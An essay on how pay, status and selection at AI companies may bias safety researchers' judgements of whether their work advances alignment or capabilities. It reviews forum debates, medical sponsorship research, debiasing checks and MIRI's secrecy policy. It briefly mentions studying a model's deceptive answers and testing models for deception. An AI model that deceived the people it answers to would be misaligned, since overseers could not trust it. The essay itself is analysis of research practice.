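If most people at a company think its work does little harm, rewards such as pay and status could have produced this agreement by affecting who works there, what colleagues expect of one another, or what each person wants to believe. An outsider should draw different conclusions in each case.

Selection happens when companies choose staff, when people accept or refuse jobs, and when audiences decide whom to listen to. Suppose a company offers jobs to 100 researchers, half of whom think its work does more harm than good. If 40 of the 50 who approve of the work accept, along with 10 of the 50 who disapprove, 80% of the new staff approve. If half of the disapproving staff then leave within a year, approval rises to 89%. A poll of the company's experts would show this large majority even though the original 100 were evenly split and nobody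 changed their mind or reasoned badly.

An outsider to the field told Ngo that competitive fields tend to promote people who seek power, so the best-known people in a field may be unusually ambitious even if most of their colleagues aren't. The conduct of a few leaders therefore wouldn't show that the whole field is deceiving itself. The outsider added that a good person who understands this has a reason to seek power too, and that other people will find it hard to tell the two kinds of ambition apart.

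One case suggests that people can lose a job offer over what they say in public, even at a safety organisation with no models to sell. Ngo reported in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that an organisation called Resolution offered him a job and later changed its mind. Someone involved worried that his controversial tweets would put off academics who were new to alignment, though Ngo didn't get the sense that any particular academic had complained. By Ngo's account, this person said that equivalent left-wing posts would have led to the same decision. The episode isn't evidence that safety groups turn away critics of AI companies, because the objection was apparently to his politics.

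Socialisation means taking on the standards of the people around you. The best description of it in the thread comes from someone who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018. The department tried to earn either good publicity or none, and a researcher who caused controversy could expect a stern email or a meeting. If anyone asked researchers about the risk of human extinction from AI, the department guided them to call such talk alarmism rooted in science fiction and to turn to uses of AI in health or climate. Changing this advice took months of internal argument. The writer attributed the resistance to middle managers who didn't know enough to see that powerful AI might be near, not to senior leaders. The writer also recalled that it was socially easier to express vague distrust of rival laboratories than to propose safety work with them, and declined to give more detail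 because the old training in caution was still too strong.

Things improved at DeepMind as supporting safety came to reflect well on people. The same pressure that had once discouraged staff from discussing the risk later encouraged them to discuss it, so the amount of agreement in either period was weak evidence of how large the risk was.

Self-justification, the shift in opinion that follows a free choice, does not depend on colleagues, so it should last longer than socialisation. A person who moves from a company to a university gets new colleagues with new standards, but still has the same past choices to defend.

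Ngo thinks the effects of company life are visible at Anthropic. He writes that no employee has publicly resigned over the company's change from holding back on capabilities to pushing the frontier, and he takes this as a sign that people there adjusted gradually. All three processes would produce the same result, but so would an honest belief that the new strategy is right. Ngo's count also wouldn't include anyone who left over the change without saying so publicly.

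### What Kulveit's group gave up

At its retreat in early 2023, Kulveit's group in Prague decided not to write up its ideas for getting more out of language models. In August 2026 he imagined a version of the group that had pursued the ideas, and thought it would possibly have grown and made its members richer and better known. The real group had trouble keeping people and finding funding, and got "~zero credit for steps not taken". A sympathetic reader put the group's total funding at around $2 million, about as much as the average OpenAI employee gets in stock in 16 months. Kulveit replied that the difficulties were mostly between 2023 and 2025, and that the group had since received more money and was growing reasonably fast.

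Nobody can check what would have happened to the imaginary group, and small theory groups may struggle for money whatever they publish. The lack of credit may also be partly fair. By early 2023 other researchers had already published evidence that models do better when they write out their reasoning, so the group's silence about this probably delayed very little. But Kulveit's complaint applies equally to people whose silence did matter.

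Kulveit's second example was Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo had praised for integrity. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, left on principle, and warned the public about AI with the authority of a former insider. Kulveit argued that someone with even more integrity and foresight would never have joined, and that hardly anyone would have heard of that person. He added that Ngo's own audience comes partly from having worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo largely accepted this, and said readders should be more sceptical of his advice because he gives it with money and prestige he got from OpenAI. He also said Ben Hoffman had been making roughly the same argument as Ngo for years without the wider community noticing much.

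Ngo's main answer was that communities that give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, and that they can stay small and leave out people who find the sacrifice too hard. He has acted on this to some extent. In *ricraz's Shortform*, he lists Kulveit's group among the recipients of his donations, as a bet on Kulveit's research taste.

### Do rewards change beliefs or only actions?

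The safety researcher who could earn ten times as much, whom others in the thread call John, thought Kulveit's account was true but "missing a mood". John said he would much rather stay alive than have a few million dollars. He rewrote Kulveit's comparison so that the imaginary group grew and became famous but also, in expectation, made its members and everyone they loved die sooner. He thought trouble with funding was obviously better than that. He accepted that a risky trade sometimes makes sense on reflection, but he suspected that anyone who starts the calculation without feeling what is at stake may be looking for an excuse.

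Kulveit replied that most people can't keep this up in a healthy way. This puzzled another commenter, who could understand people who openly preferred the money but denied that everyone rationalises. The commenter thought that being honest with oneself must be healthier.

In response, Kulveit argued that rewards shift beliefs as well as actions, because people don't cleanly separate what they want from what they believe. In his view, a reward can change even beliefs that people never put into words, and the whole community's judgement suffers because they then share those beliefs with others.

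Kulveit thought that he, John and perhaps tens of others he knew could resist. He said most people who resist do so by letting one fear overrule everything else they want, much as some people avoid sex for fear of hell. He called this an internal dictatorship, and thought it was unhealthy and a poor state of mind for conceptual research. He guessed it would be better to change what people get rewarded for than to rely on self-sacrifice.

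John agreed that this described most people, but said that whenever he feels drawn towards mainstream status, he thinks "IT'S A TRAP!" In his view, people who chase that kind of status mostly learn to conform and end up with less power than they expected. He thought that noticing the trap ought to be a teachable skill, but that in practice people seem to have to learn it from bad experience. Someone replied that the trap does at least come with a lot of money, which makes everyday life much nicer.

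John's argument from survival is weaker than it sounds, because one person gets the salary while everyone shares the danger. Suppose a job pays $1.5 million a year more than the alternative and raises the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million. Someone who values their own life and the lives of twenty people they love at $10 million each has an expected loss of only $210. Across eight billion people, though, the same increase in risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so the job looks terrible only to someone who also counts strangers. This supports Kulveit's preference for changing the rewards, since even a person who judges the risk accurately has no reason to refuse the job if they mainly care about family and friends.

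The alarm is a useful prompt to check one's reasoning, but it can't show whether the work is good. Good research sometimes brings status, and a person who always backs away from status will miss that research. The alarm also responds only to mainstream status. John posts on a forum where many people admire anyone who turns down a job at an AI company, and his method wouldn't warn him about that kind of approval.

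There is also some evidence against the broadest form of Kulveit's claim. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI may be developing faster than people can control, as 金融界 reports. These employees kept their jobs while holding an alarming belief about AI in general. If their pay has changed their beliefs, it has probably changed a narrower belief that is easier to distort, about how much their own work adds to the danger.

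### People who went the other way

Christiano, Hilton and Barnes all left well-paid jobs at AI companies for small research groups, so rewards don't decide everything. Irving left DeepMind for the British government's AI safety institute. He wrote that the case for doing safety work inside companies was correct in many instances, but that he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". Ngo gives Irving and Christiano only a little credit for moving into government, because government offers a different kind of power. That seems ungenerous to Christiano, who went first to a small theory group and has recently cut back his government work to do more theory.

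Giving up money and reputation early in a career is better evidence of willingness to sacrifice them than leaving after several years. Ngo had less of both when he left DeepMind in 2020 for conceptual research at Cambridge. He thinks he deserves more credit for that than for leaving OpenAI, which he did mainly because his team was closed. A commenter who had quit a job to help lead the German branch of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, had hardly any money left but felt no sacrifice, and thought that well-paid friends were the ones giving something up. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warned that AI companies are drawing professors and students away from universities, and that society risks losing the expertise to govern what these companies build.

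Nobody knows how many people have refused to work at AI companies, since, as one commenter noted, it is usually impossible to tell someone who declined from someone who couldn't get hired. Known refusals therefore understate the number of people who resist the rewards, and they come disproportionately from people who want to discuss their decision.

Marks is a different sort of counterexample, because he still works at Anthropic but expresses views that don't help it recruit people to build models. He told Ngo that speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world, and suggested METR, several other outside groups and safety teams at the companies as much better options. He also thinks one more safety-minded employee at Anthropic would add little to such employees' political influence there.

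Status also depends on the social circle. One participant complained that the safety community respects people from AI companies far more than theorists such as Scott Garrabrant of MIRI. As a test, the participant had searched YouTube and found many talks and interviews with Ngo but only a couple of presentations by Garrabrant. Habryka replied that among the people immediately around him, having worked on capabilities at a company badly hurt someone's reputation, and that he would much sooner invite Garrabrant to a private event. Another person from the same circle deliberately keeps a social distance from anyone who joins a company. A fourth participant said that around LessWrong and MIRI, a company job counts against people until they give good reasons for it, but in the larger professional world of effective altruism, company employees look like the experts and have the money.

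The search test was weak, because some people dislike giving talks. Even so, the exchange undermines the idea that status always pushes researchers towards capabilities. Status may make a researcher in Habryka's social circle too quick to call a project harmful, just as it may make one at OpenAI too slow to do so.

Critics can also gain from their criticism, as a commenter reminded Ngo, but this motive leads to different errors. Another commenter thought that AI ethics researchers sought influence at least as much as the safety community did and used it to draw attention away from the most serious dangers, but that their dislike of AI kept them from accidentally making it more powerful. A critic's mistakes mostly waste or discourage useful research, while a company researcher's mistakes can bring dangerous AI closer. The two groups' financial rewards are also very unequal, and critics may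 not stay independent of company money. One commenter worried that if Anthropic gave away $5 billion, the money would go to people who already had status or who courted the donors, and that new graduates would follow the jobs it paid for.

### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medical researchers have measured something similar. The 2017 edition of a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues drew on 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with unsponsored ones. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 50 out of 100 unsponsored studies found that a product worked, one would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to find the same.

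The sponsored studies were no worse on the standard checks of method, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their results. The usual tests of quality mostly failed to detect whatever caused the difference. A sponsor can compare its drug with a weak rival or an unsuitable dose, or decline to publish a disappointing trial, and every published step will still look sound.

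A researcher who chooses which effects of a project to estimate, and which alternative to compare it with, can reach a convenient answer without making any error that a reviewer would catch. Some papers probably also draw conclusions that don't match their results, by reporting a more useful model and describing it as progress in alignment.

The size of the sponsorship effect in drug research doesn't carry over to AI safety. Lundh and colleagues could calculate a ratio because many sponsored and unsponsored studies had asked similar questions and given countable answers. Hardly anyone has estimated how much sooner a given safety project will bring dangerous AI, let alone two teams with different funding. AI safety also lacks a neutral group to serve as the baseline, since people outside the companies have reputations and donors of their own. The bias in AI could be larger, because drug companies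 must satisfy regulators before they can sell a product, while nobody checks a researcher's private guess about acceleration. It could also be smaller, because many safety researchers entered the field out of fear of the outcome they would be underestimating.

Medical sponsorship is also poor evidence for Kulveit's claim about belief. Manufacturers may get favourable results partly because they pay for trials of products that already look promising, or hire investigators who already think well of the products. Either practice would raise the ratio without changing anyone's beliefs.

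## Checks against self-deception

An AI researcher's estimate of whether their work advances alignment or capabilities can be biased even if every published step looks sound, as can happen in a sponsored drug trial. Checks therefore have to cover choices that readers don't see, such as which numbers the researcher calculated twice and whose advice they asked for. Psychologists have tested a few such checks on people in other fields, mostly law, and forum users have proposed several more. A determined person can get around all of them.

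### Writing the estimate down first

Before starting a project, a researcher can write down the three guesses behind U, the number of days d, the chance that someone else would get the same result anyway, and the best alternative use of their time. They should also write down how much weight they give each reason and what finding would make them stop, then date the page and give a copy to a colleague.

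Writing reasons and estimates on a dated page makes it harder to quietly replace a reason after it fails. It also helps prevent rechecking only unwelcome numbers, provided the researcher agrees in advance to redo every estimate if they redo one. The researcher can also require a safety margin. In the imaginary field of 1,000 researchers, project A seemed to yield 6 units and lose one day, while project B would yield 3 units in the same time. For A to beat B even if its yield were half the estimate and its loss were twice the estimate (about 5.5 units), its estimated yield would have to be about 17 units.

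People who forecast their own success tend to need a margin for overconfidence. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) asked 481 American lawyers to name a minimum goal for a case set for trial and estimate their chance of reaching it. Those who were 86% to 100% confident succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) reports that experience didn't help.

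In the earlier example, a result would bring dangerous AI ten days closer if nobody else were about to find it. A researcher who is 93% sure that somebody else is about to find it will estimate the expected effect at 0.7 days. If researchers are as overconfident as those lawyers, the estimate should be three days. Nobody has shown that they are, but the example shows that a little overconfidence can make the expected harm look much smaller than it is.

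In *What just happened?*, Ngo asks people to state publicly the beliefs on which a big decision depends, and to admit it later if those beliefs prove wrong or if the decision now depends on different ones. He invites readers to hold him to his own standard for valuable research, which is integrity and deep scientific understanding.

The easiest way to defeat this check is to write the page after deciding. Someone can also inflate the initial yield so that it survives the margin, or choose a stopping condition that can't occur, such as "if the direction no longer seems promising". A better condition includes a specific result and a date.

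### Arguing the opposite case

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They randomly assigned each student to play the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, or the driver. The students guessed what a judge had awarded and were rewarded for accuracy. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle while legal fees mounted.

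On average, the motorcyclists' guesses at the judge's award were $21,783 higher than the drivers', though the judge had awarded only $30,560. Among pairs who first had to list the weaknesses of their own case, the gap was $4,676. Nine of the 26 pairs who made no list failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 who made one. In an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune, so knowing about motivated reasoning probably does little to protect against it.

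The bias is well supported. Spamann (2024) notes that other researchers replicated the original role-playing experiments in 2019. It is less certain that listing weaknesses reduces the bias, because the instructions also told students which way their guesses tended to be wrong, and some may have just adjusted their answers. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, removed a sentence they thought too suggestive and ran a similar test on 468 law students. Listing weaknesses again reduced the bias in students' predictions of the judge's award, but not in their opinions of a fair settlement.

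The exercise also failed with practising lawyers, whose forecasts became no more accurate when Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked them why they might miss their goals. The researchers suggested that people with more invested in real cases may be harder to correct. Other results are modest. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated suppliers after seeing a high starting figure. Considering the opposite lowered some of their ratings by about a third of a standard deviation and left others unchanged.

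A researcher judging their own project is more like the practising lawyers than the students, so they should expect less benefit than Babcock and colleagues found. The exercise will probably help more with estimating d, which is a prediction, like predicting the judge's award, than with judging whether a finding is "relevant", which is closer to an opinion about fairness.

The method can also push an honest estimate in the wrong direction. One explanation of why it works, described in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, is that people faced with two possibilities settle on an estimate between them. Most papers barely speed anything up, so a researcher who has correctly estimated d at an hour could end up with a figure that is far too high after imagining the paper transforming the industry.

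People asked to list weaknesses can do so without really trying, or not do it at all. Seven students in Stark and Milyavsky's study listed none, although the instructions told them to. A researcher might list only harmless weaknesses, such as a shortage of computing time. It is better to have a critic of the project write the list, or at least read it and say whether it includes their main objection.

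### Asking people with no stake

People notice bias in others more easily than in themselves, which is the main reason to ask an outsider. The researcher should choose the outsiders before knowing their opinions, give them the evidence on both sides, and get their estimates before revealing their own. A researcher who asks only friends, or keeps asking until someone agrees, gets approval rather than a check on their judgment.

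Outsiders also need to be accurate. The TASTE study suggests that a disinterested safety researcher picks the better of two proposals about 62% of the time. If five such people judged separately and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 72% of the time. The gain shrinks if all five trained in the same programme.

Expecting to explain oneself to an outsider may help even if the outsider has nothing useful to say, though the evidence is indirect. Stark and Milyavsky found more bias among students with a strong need for closure (a preference for any definite answer over an open question), and they cite studies in which accountability to others reduced that need. Paying people to be accurate seems to help less. Stark and Milyavsky also cite an experiment in which students playing prosecutors and defence lawyers could earn 100 euros for predicting a court's ruling correctly,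 and the money did not reduce their bias.

Colleagues with no stake in a project may still share a stake in the company. So at least one of the outsiders should come from elsewhere, which is difficult when the details are confidential.

### Would you give it to every developer?

To decide whether to publish, Marks asks whether it would be good for every AI developer to know about his work. This test is meant to counter the wish to see one's own employer win. A researcher who is glad to help OpenAI only while working there should notice that their judgment depends on who employs them.

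Passing the test doesn't show that d is small. Christiano was happy to publish RLHF, and companies everywhere used it. The test is about who benefits, and a result can benefit every developer by speeding them all up. Gleave (2025) argues in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that safety researchers should want techniques so effective that they become competitive advantages, because companies in several countries now build the most advanced models and people are only as safe as the least safe model. If Gleave is right, the most valuable safety results are also the ones companies have most reason to keep secret and will put into products fastest.

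A researcher can fail the test without having bad motives. In the d0themath thread, Baker argued that AI companies should keep much of their alignment research private by default, so that any profit from it goes to those who paid for it. Someone who accepted this could withhold work without wanting to win a race. But the argument is very convenient for a company, and anyone who uses it should be willing to share the work with competitors for a price.

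Researchers can easily imagine passing the test because they don't have to publish anything. What they actually released over the past two years, and what they held back and why, is better evidence. Marks has proposed turning the question into an obligation by requiring AI companies to devote a substantial share of their computing power to research that they then make public.

### Looking back

A retrospective compares the written estimate with what happened. The researcher should schedule it at the start of the project, because people seldom feel like reviewing a project that went badly. It should cover who used the result, whether anyone used it for alignment, whether others published something similar, and which reasons in the estimate turned out to be wrong.

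Without the original written record, a researcher must judge from memory, and people tend to see the past as more predictable than it was. Babcock and colleagues cite an experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff in which this tendency weakened when people gave reasons why things could have turned out differently. A researcher can do the same by explaining how a successful project might have failed.

Recording predictions in advance also helps separate good judgement from luck. Marks listed ways AI could be in a worse state today, and thought safety research deserved some of the credit. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but thought most of them were luck. If someone had written down Marks's list as predictions in 2019, with the expected causes, the two could now compare those predictions with what happened.

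Few people have published such reviews. Ngo gives Christiano some credit for his review of RLHF but finds it defensive, and says that most of the field's other influential figures haven't written one. Even a defensive review is useful because it gives critics specific claims to dispute, as it did in Habryka's argument with Christiano.

### What groups can measure and publish

A group can require every safety paper to report how its method changed the model's general abilities. Researchers choose the capability tests before running the experiment, measure the same model with and without the method, and report gains as well as losses. If they claim a better score on a safety benchmark, they should say how closely scores on that benchmark correlate with capability across models.

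Requiring researchers to report how their method affects capabilities counters the temptation to estimate only its flattering effects. They can still get around this by picking tests that the method is unlikely to affect, or by testing only small models, so someone else should choose the tests.

Some groups also withhold results. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* describes the reasoning that most research has both safety and capability uses, so people should keep it secret or disclose it carefully. MIRI went furthest, with Soares (2018) announcing in *2018 Update* that it would keep its results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected safety benefit.

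Soares admitted that nobody could tell in advance whether MIRI's theory would help capabilities. It might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds that makes results more trustworthy but not faster, in which case MIRI should tell everyone about it. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't by itself classify a picture of a cat but was central to developing the machine learning that can.

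The policy let MIRI's researchers follow any idea and make this judgement only if they wanted to publish it. Before, they had worried about an idea's consequences while they were still having it, and Soares said that many of them flinched away from ideas as a result. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would leave the room. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impression, and some of the benefit may have come from not having to write papers, which Soares had little enthusiasm for.

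Soares expected the policy to make it harder to hire, raise money, get criticism from outsiders and help other researchers. In the first year, the effects on fundraising and hiring looked mild. MIRI (2018) opened a fundraiser four days after the announcement and raised $946,981 from 345 donors, well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million. In its *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI reported three more research staff than at the time of its 2017 fundraiser and said it expected to make six to eight hires, most likely, by the end of 2019. These numbers can't show how MIRI would have done if it had kept publishing.

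The loss of outside criticism is harder to measure and bears more directly on self-deception. Withholding a result lowers d, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether U is as large as the group believes. MIRI reported that its research "continued apace", and its donors could not verify this. Soares and Yudkowsky later judged that their alignment research had failed, and by the time of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI was turning to policy and public outreach. The failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, because alignment theory may have been too hard for anybody, but outside critics might have helped MIRI find out sooner that the research was failing. A group that withholds its work can still get some outside criticism by paying a few people to read it in confidence.

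A participant in the d0themath thread wanted everybody in alignment to publish nothing. Someone replied that alignment would then progress much more slowly while capabilities research continued as usual, and that they needed numbers to settle the disagreement. Suppose secrecy made the imaginary field 10% less productive. It would lose 100 units of understanding a year, and each day of delay would add about 2.5 units, so a year of secrecy would have to delay dangerous AI by about 40 days to make up for the loss. That is a lot to expect from withholding every paper, since most of them speed up nothing, and it is much easier to justify withholding only the few that might.

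### Credit for work not done

Researchers who hold back a dangerous idea usually get no credit for it. A commenter on Ngo's post suggested that they write the idea down and publish a hash of the document, a short code calculated from its contents. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but anyone who later sees the document can check that the two match. Once someone else has made the idea public, the researchers can release the document and prove they had it first.

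Another participant had considered doing this but decided it was too much work, because proving that you had a good version of an idea takes careful writing and perhaps experiments. Someone else thought that having an idea is only a small part of what makes an advance difficult. People could also cheat by posting hashes of a hundred guesses and revealing only the one that came true. A group that gives credit this way should therefore require people to reveal the idea behind every hash after a fixed period, unless the idea is still dangerous.

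The hashes would be worth collecting even if nobody cared about credit, because they would show how long others take to find something that one person has held back. People guess at this delay when they say that someone else would have done it. Janus held back chain-of-thought prompting for a year before others found it, and a few dozen more such figures would be useful.

Another suggestion was to take credit away for harmful work, much as governments tax pollution. Unlike rewarding restraint, this avoids the problem that, as the commenter joked, anyone can claim to have not done something. But it requires an agreed estimate of the harm, and the long argument about RLHF suggests that would be hard to get.

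### Asking safety teams and funders for reasons

A company's safety team or a grantmaker can publish a statement for each large project that gives the problem it should help solve, the capability gains it might cause, who else would do the work, and what would make them stop funding it. Ngo thinks individuals should sign such statements, because nobody feels responsible for what a group says. He argues, for example, that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded much more easily when Anthropic changed its strategy and began to push the frontier.

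Writing down reasons doesn't change what people gain by ignoring them. Baker complained that nobody at Anthropic earned more for following its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments about dangerous models, or less for breaking it. Baker wanted a formal balance of powers, strong whistleblower protection, and engineers loyal to that process rather than to building powerful AI. An organisation with weaker safeguards has to rely more on the character of its staff.

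Funders can be biased too, since a grantmaker who has backed a field for years won't want to read that it mostly helped capabilities. Requiring reasons could also favour people who write well or propose predictable projects. The milestone for Olah's early work on circuits, which both Ngo and many of his critics admire, would have been hard to state. Funders could set aside some money for exploration and ask the researchers it supports only how they will handle a dangerous finding.

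### Rules or case-by-case judgement

All these procedures are meant to improve judgements about a single project. Ngo has little faith in such judgements, including his own, and prefers principles that rely on them less. He wants people to choose as if they were deciding for many others, and to be very sceptical of any argument that depends on timing their own contribution just right.

Ngo gives other reasons for the first principle besides the links between people's decisions. A person who is right about AI risk when most people aren't may be right about other things too, and so have more influence than they expect. Underestimating one's influence is also a worse mistake than overestimating it, because it happens exactly when one's actions matter most. He suggests erring toward applying the principle too often, even if that wastes some good opportunities.

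The result of applying the principle depends on how people describe their choice. The same job can fit both "everyone who cares about safety joins an AI company," which sounds bad, and "everyone who cares about safety tests models for deception," which sounds good. Someone who wants the job will think of the second. People can also look for a convenient rule or find a loophole in an inconvenient one. For example, they might interpret "don't advance capabilities" as allowing any improvement that another company has already made.

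A rule is harder to change unnoticed than an estimate. If a community has agreed on a rule, a member who abandons it has to explain why. Someone who judges each case separately can reverse their position every year and attribute it to new evidence, sometimes correctly.

Strict norms can also exclude people who would have done good. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's post was glad on balance that Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but would advise the average graduate of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, against taking a similar job. The participant's reason was that most graduates wouldn't notice the pressure changing them. The advice is sensible, but anyone who hears it can decide they are the exception. Ngo replied that he and Kokotajlo had not joined OpenAI planning to learn how to deal with untrustworthy institutions, and that most alignment people there had become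 worse at it. He accepts that a community with strict norms will be smaller.

Marks objected to restrictions on what people may study. Anyone who investigates alignment will run into questions about capabilities, and he thinks that people who avoid those questions do worse science and that secrecy holds science back. Ngo answered that he doesn't want forbidden questions either. So neither defends a rule about which questions to ask, and MIRI's experience suggests that such a rule would have serious drawbacks even when people impose it on themselves. Rules about what to publish, whom to work for and when to stop are easier to defend.

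Whether a rule works better than judgement depends on how many of the tempting projects are good and on who is judging. Suppose a good project is one unit better than a safe alternative and a bad one is one unit worse. The table shows the total gain or loss for 100 projects. As in the earlier example, the researcher with a stake approves 95% of good projects and 80% of bad ones, and the accurate outsider approves 80% and 20%. The ordinary outsider is right 62% of the time.

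| Good projects out of 100 | Refuse them all | Researcher with a stake decides | Accurate outsider decides | Ordinary outsider decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | −45 | 0 | −18 |
| 40 | 0 | −10 | +20 | +2 |
| 60 | 0 | +25 | +40 | +22 |
| 80 | 0 | +60 | +60 | +42 |

If Baker is right that most interpretability projects do more for capabilities than for alignment, researchers should follow a rule against interpretability projects unless they can find an outsider who judges them accurately. If most projects do more for alignment, researchers can trust their own judgment, and an ordinary outsider would do slightly worse by rejecting too many. But people also have a stake in their opinion of how many projects are good. A reasonable compromise is to apply the rule by default to the kinds of work that have gone wrong before, such as making models easier to sell or cheaper to run, and to let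 only outsiders grant exceptions.

### The researcher with the redundant components

The researcher from the opening example, who found redundant components while studying a model's deceptive answers, can publish the work, tell only a few colleagues, or switch to another problem. Suppose each option takes another year. In their first estimate, a full paper would yield 6 units of understanding. Revealing the redundancy would bring dangerous AI ten days closer if nobody else were about to find it, but they are 95% sure that somebody is. The expected speedup is therefore half a day, and publishing looks excellent.

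The researcher then asks a colleague who dislikes the project to write the opposite case. The colleague points out that nobody has reported the redundancy in three years of similar work, that the researcher has unusual access to the model, and that an engineer has already asked for the data. Two outsiders who have read the evidence, but not the researcher's number, put the chance at about 75%. The researcher also deletes the redundant components and finds that the model needs much less computing for the same level of ability, so there is no reason to reduce the ten days.

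The publication test helps most when they apply it to each finding separately. They would be glad for every developer to know why the model deceives people, but not to get a cheaper model. They could therefore publish the explanation and leave out the redundancy, an option missing from the original list. Suppose the less complete paper yields 5 units, and there is a one in ten chance that readers will work out the rest.

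| Option | Understanding gained | Net if 95% sure that others will find it | Net if 75% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 6 | +4.6 | −0.8 |
| Publish without the redundancy | 5 | +4.9 | +4.3 |
| Tell a few colleagues | 2 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Switch to a project like B (3 units in two years) | 1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

Publishing everything is best only if the researcher is more than about 96% sure that others will find the redundancy, and nobody should be that sure after hearing the outsiders' estimates. A rule against releasing efficiency gains would have given the same answer with less work. The rule would be less helpful if the explanation made no sense without the redundancy. The choice would then be between publishing everything and telling a few colleagues, and publishing would be better if the chance of others finding the redundancy were above about 85%. The researcher's and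 the outsiders' estimates fall on opposite sides of that figure, so the decision is better handed to someone else.

Leaving something out of a paper has its own risks. Other scientists can't check a result if they don't know what is missing, and a researcher could use the same excuse to hide an embarrassing finding. So a researcher who leaves out a result should tell the journal's editor or a trusted group, and post a hash of the full version. If another team publishes the redundancy two months later, the researcher will know roughly how much sooner their own paper would have given it to the companies, and can compare that with the 95% they wrote down at the start.
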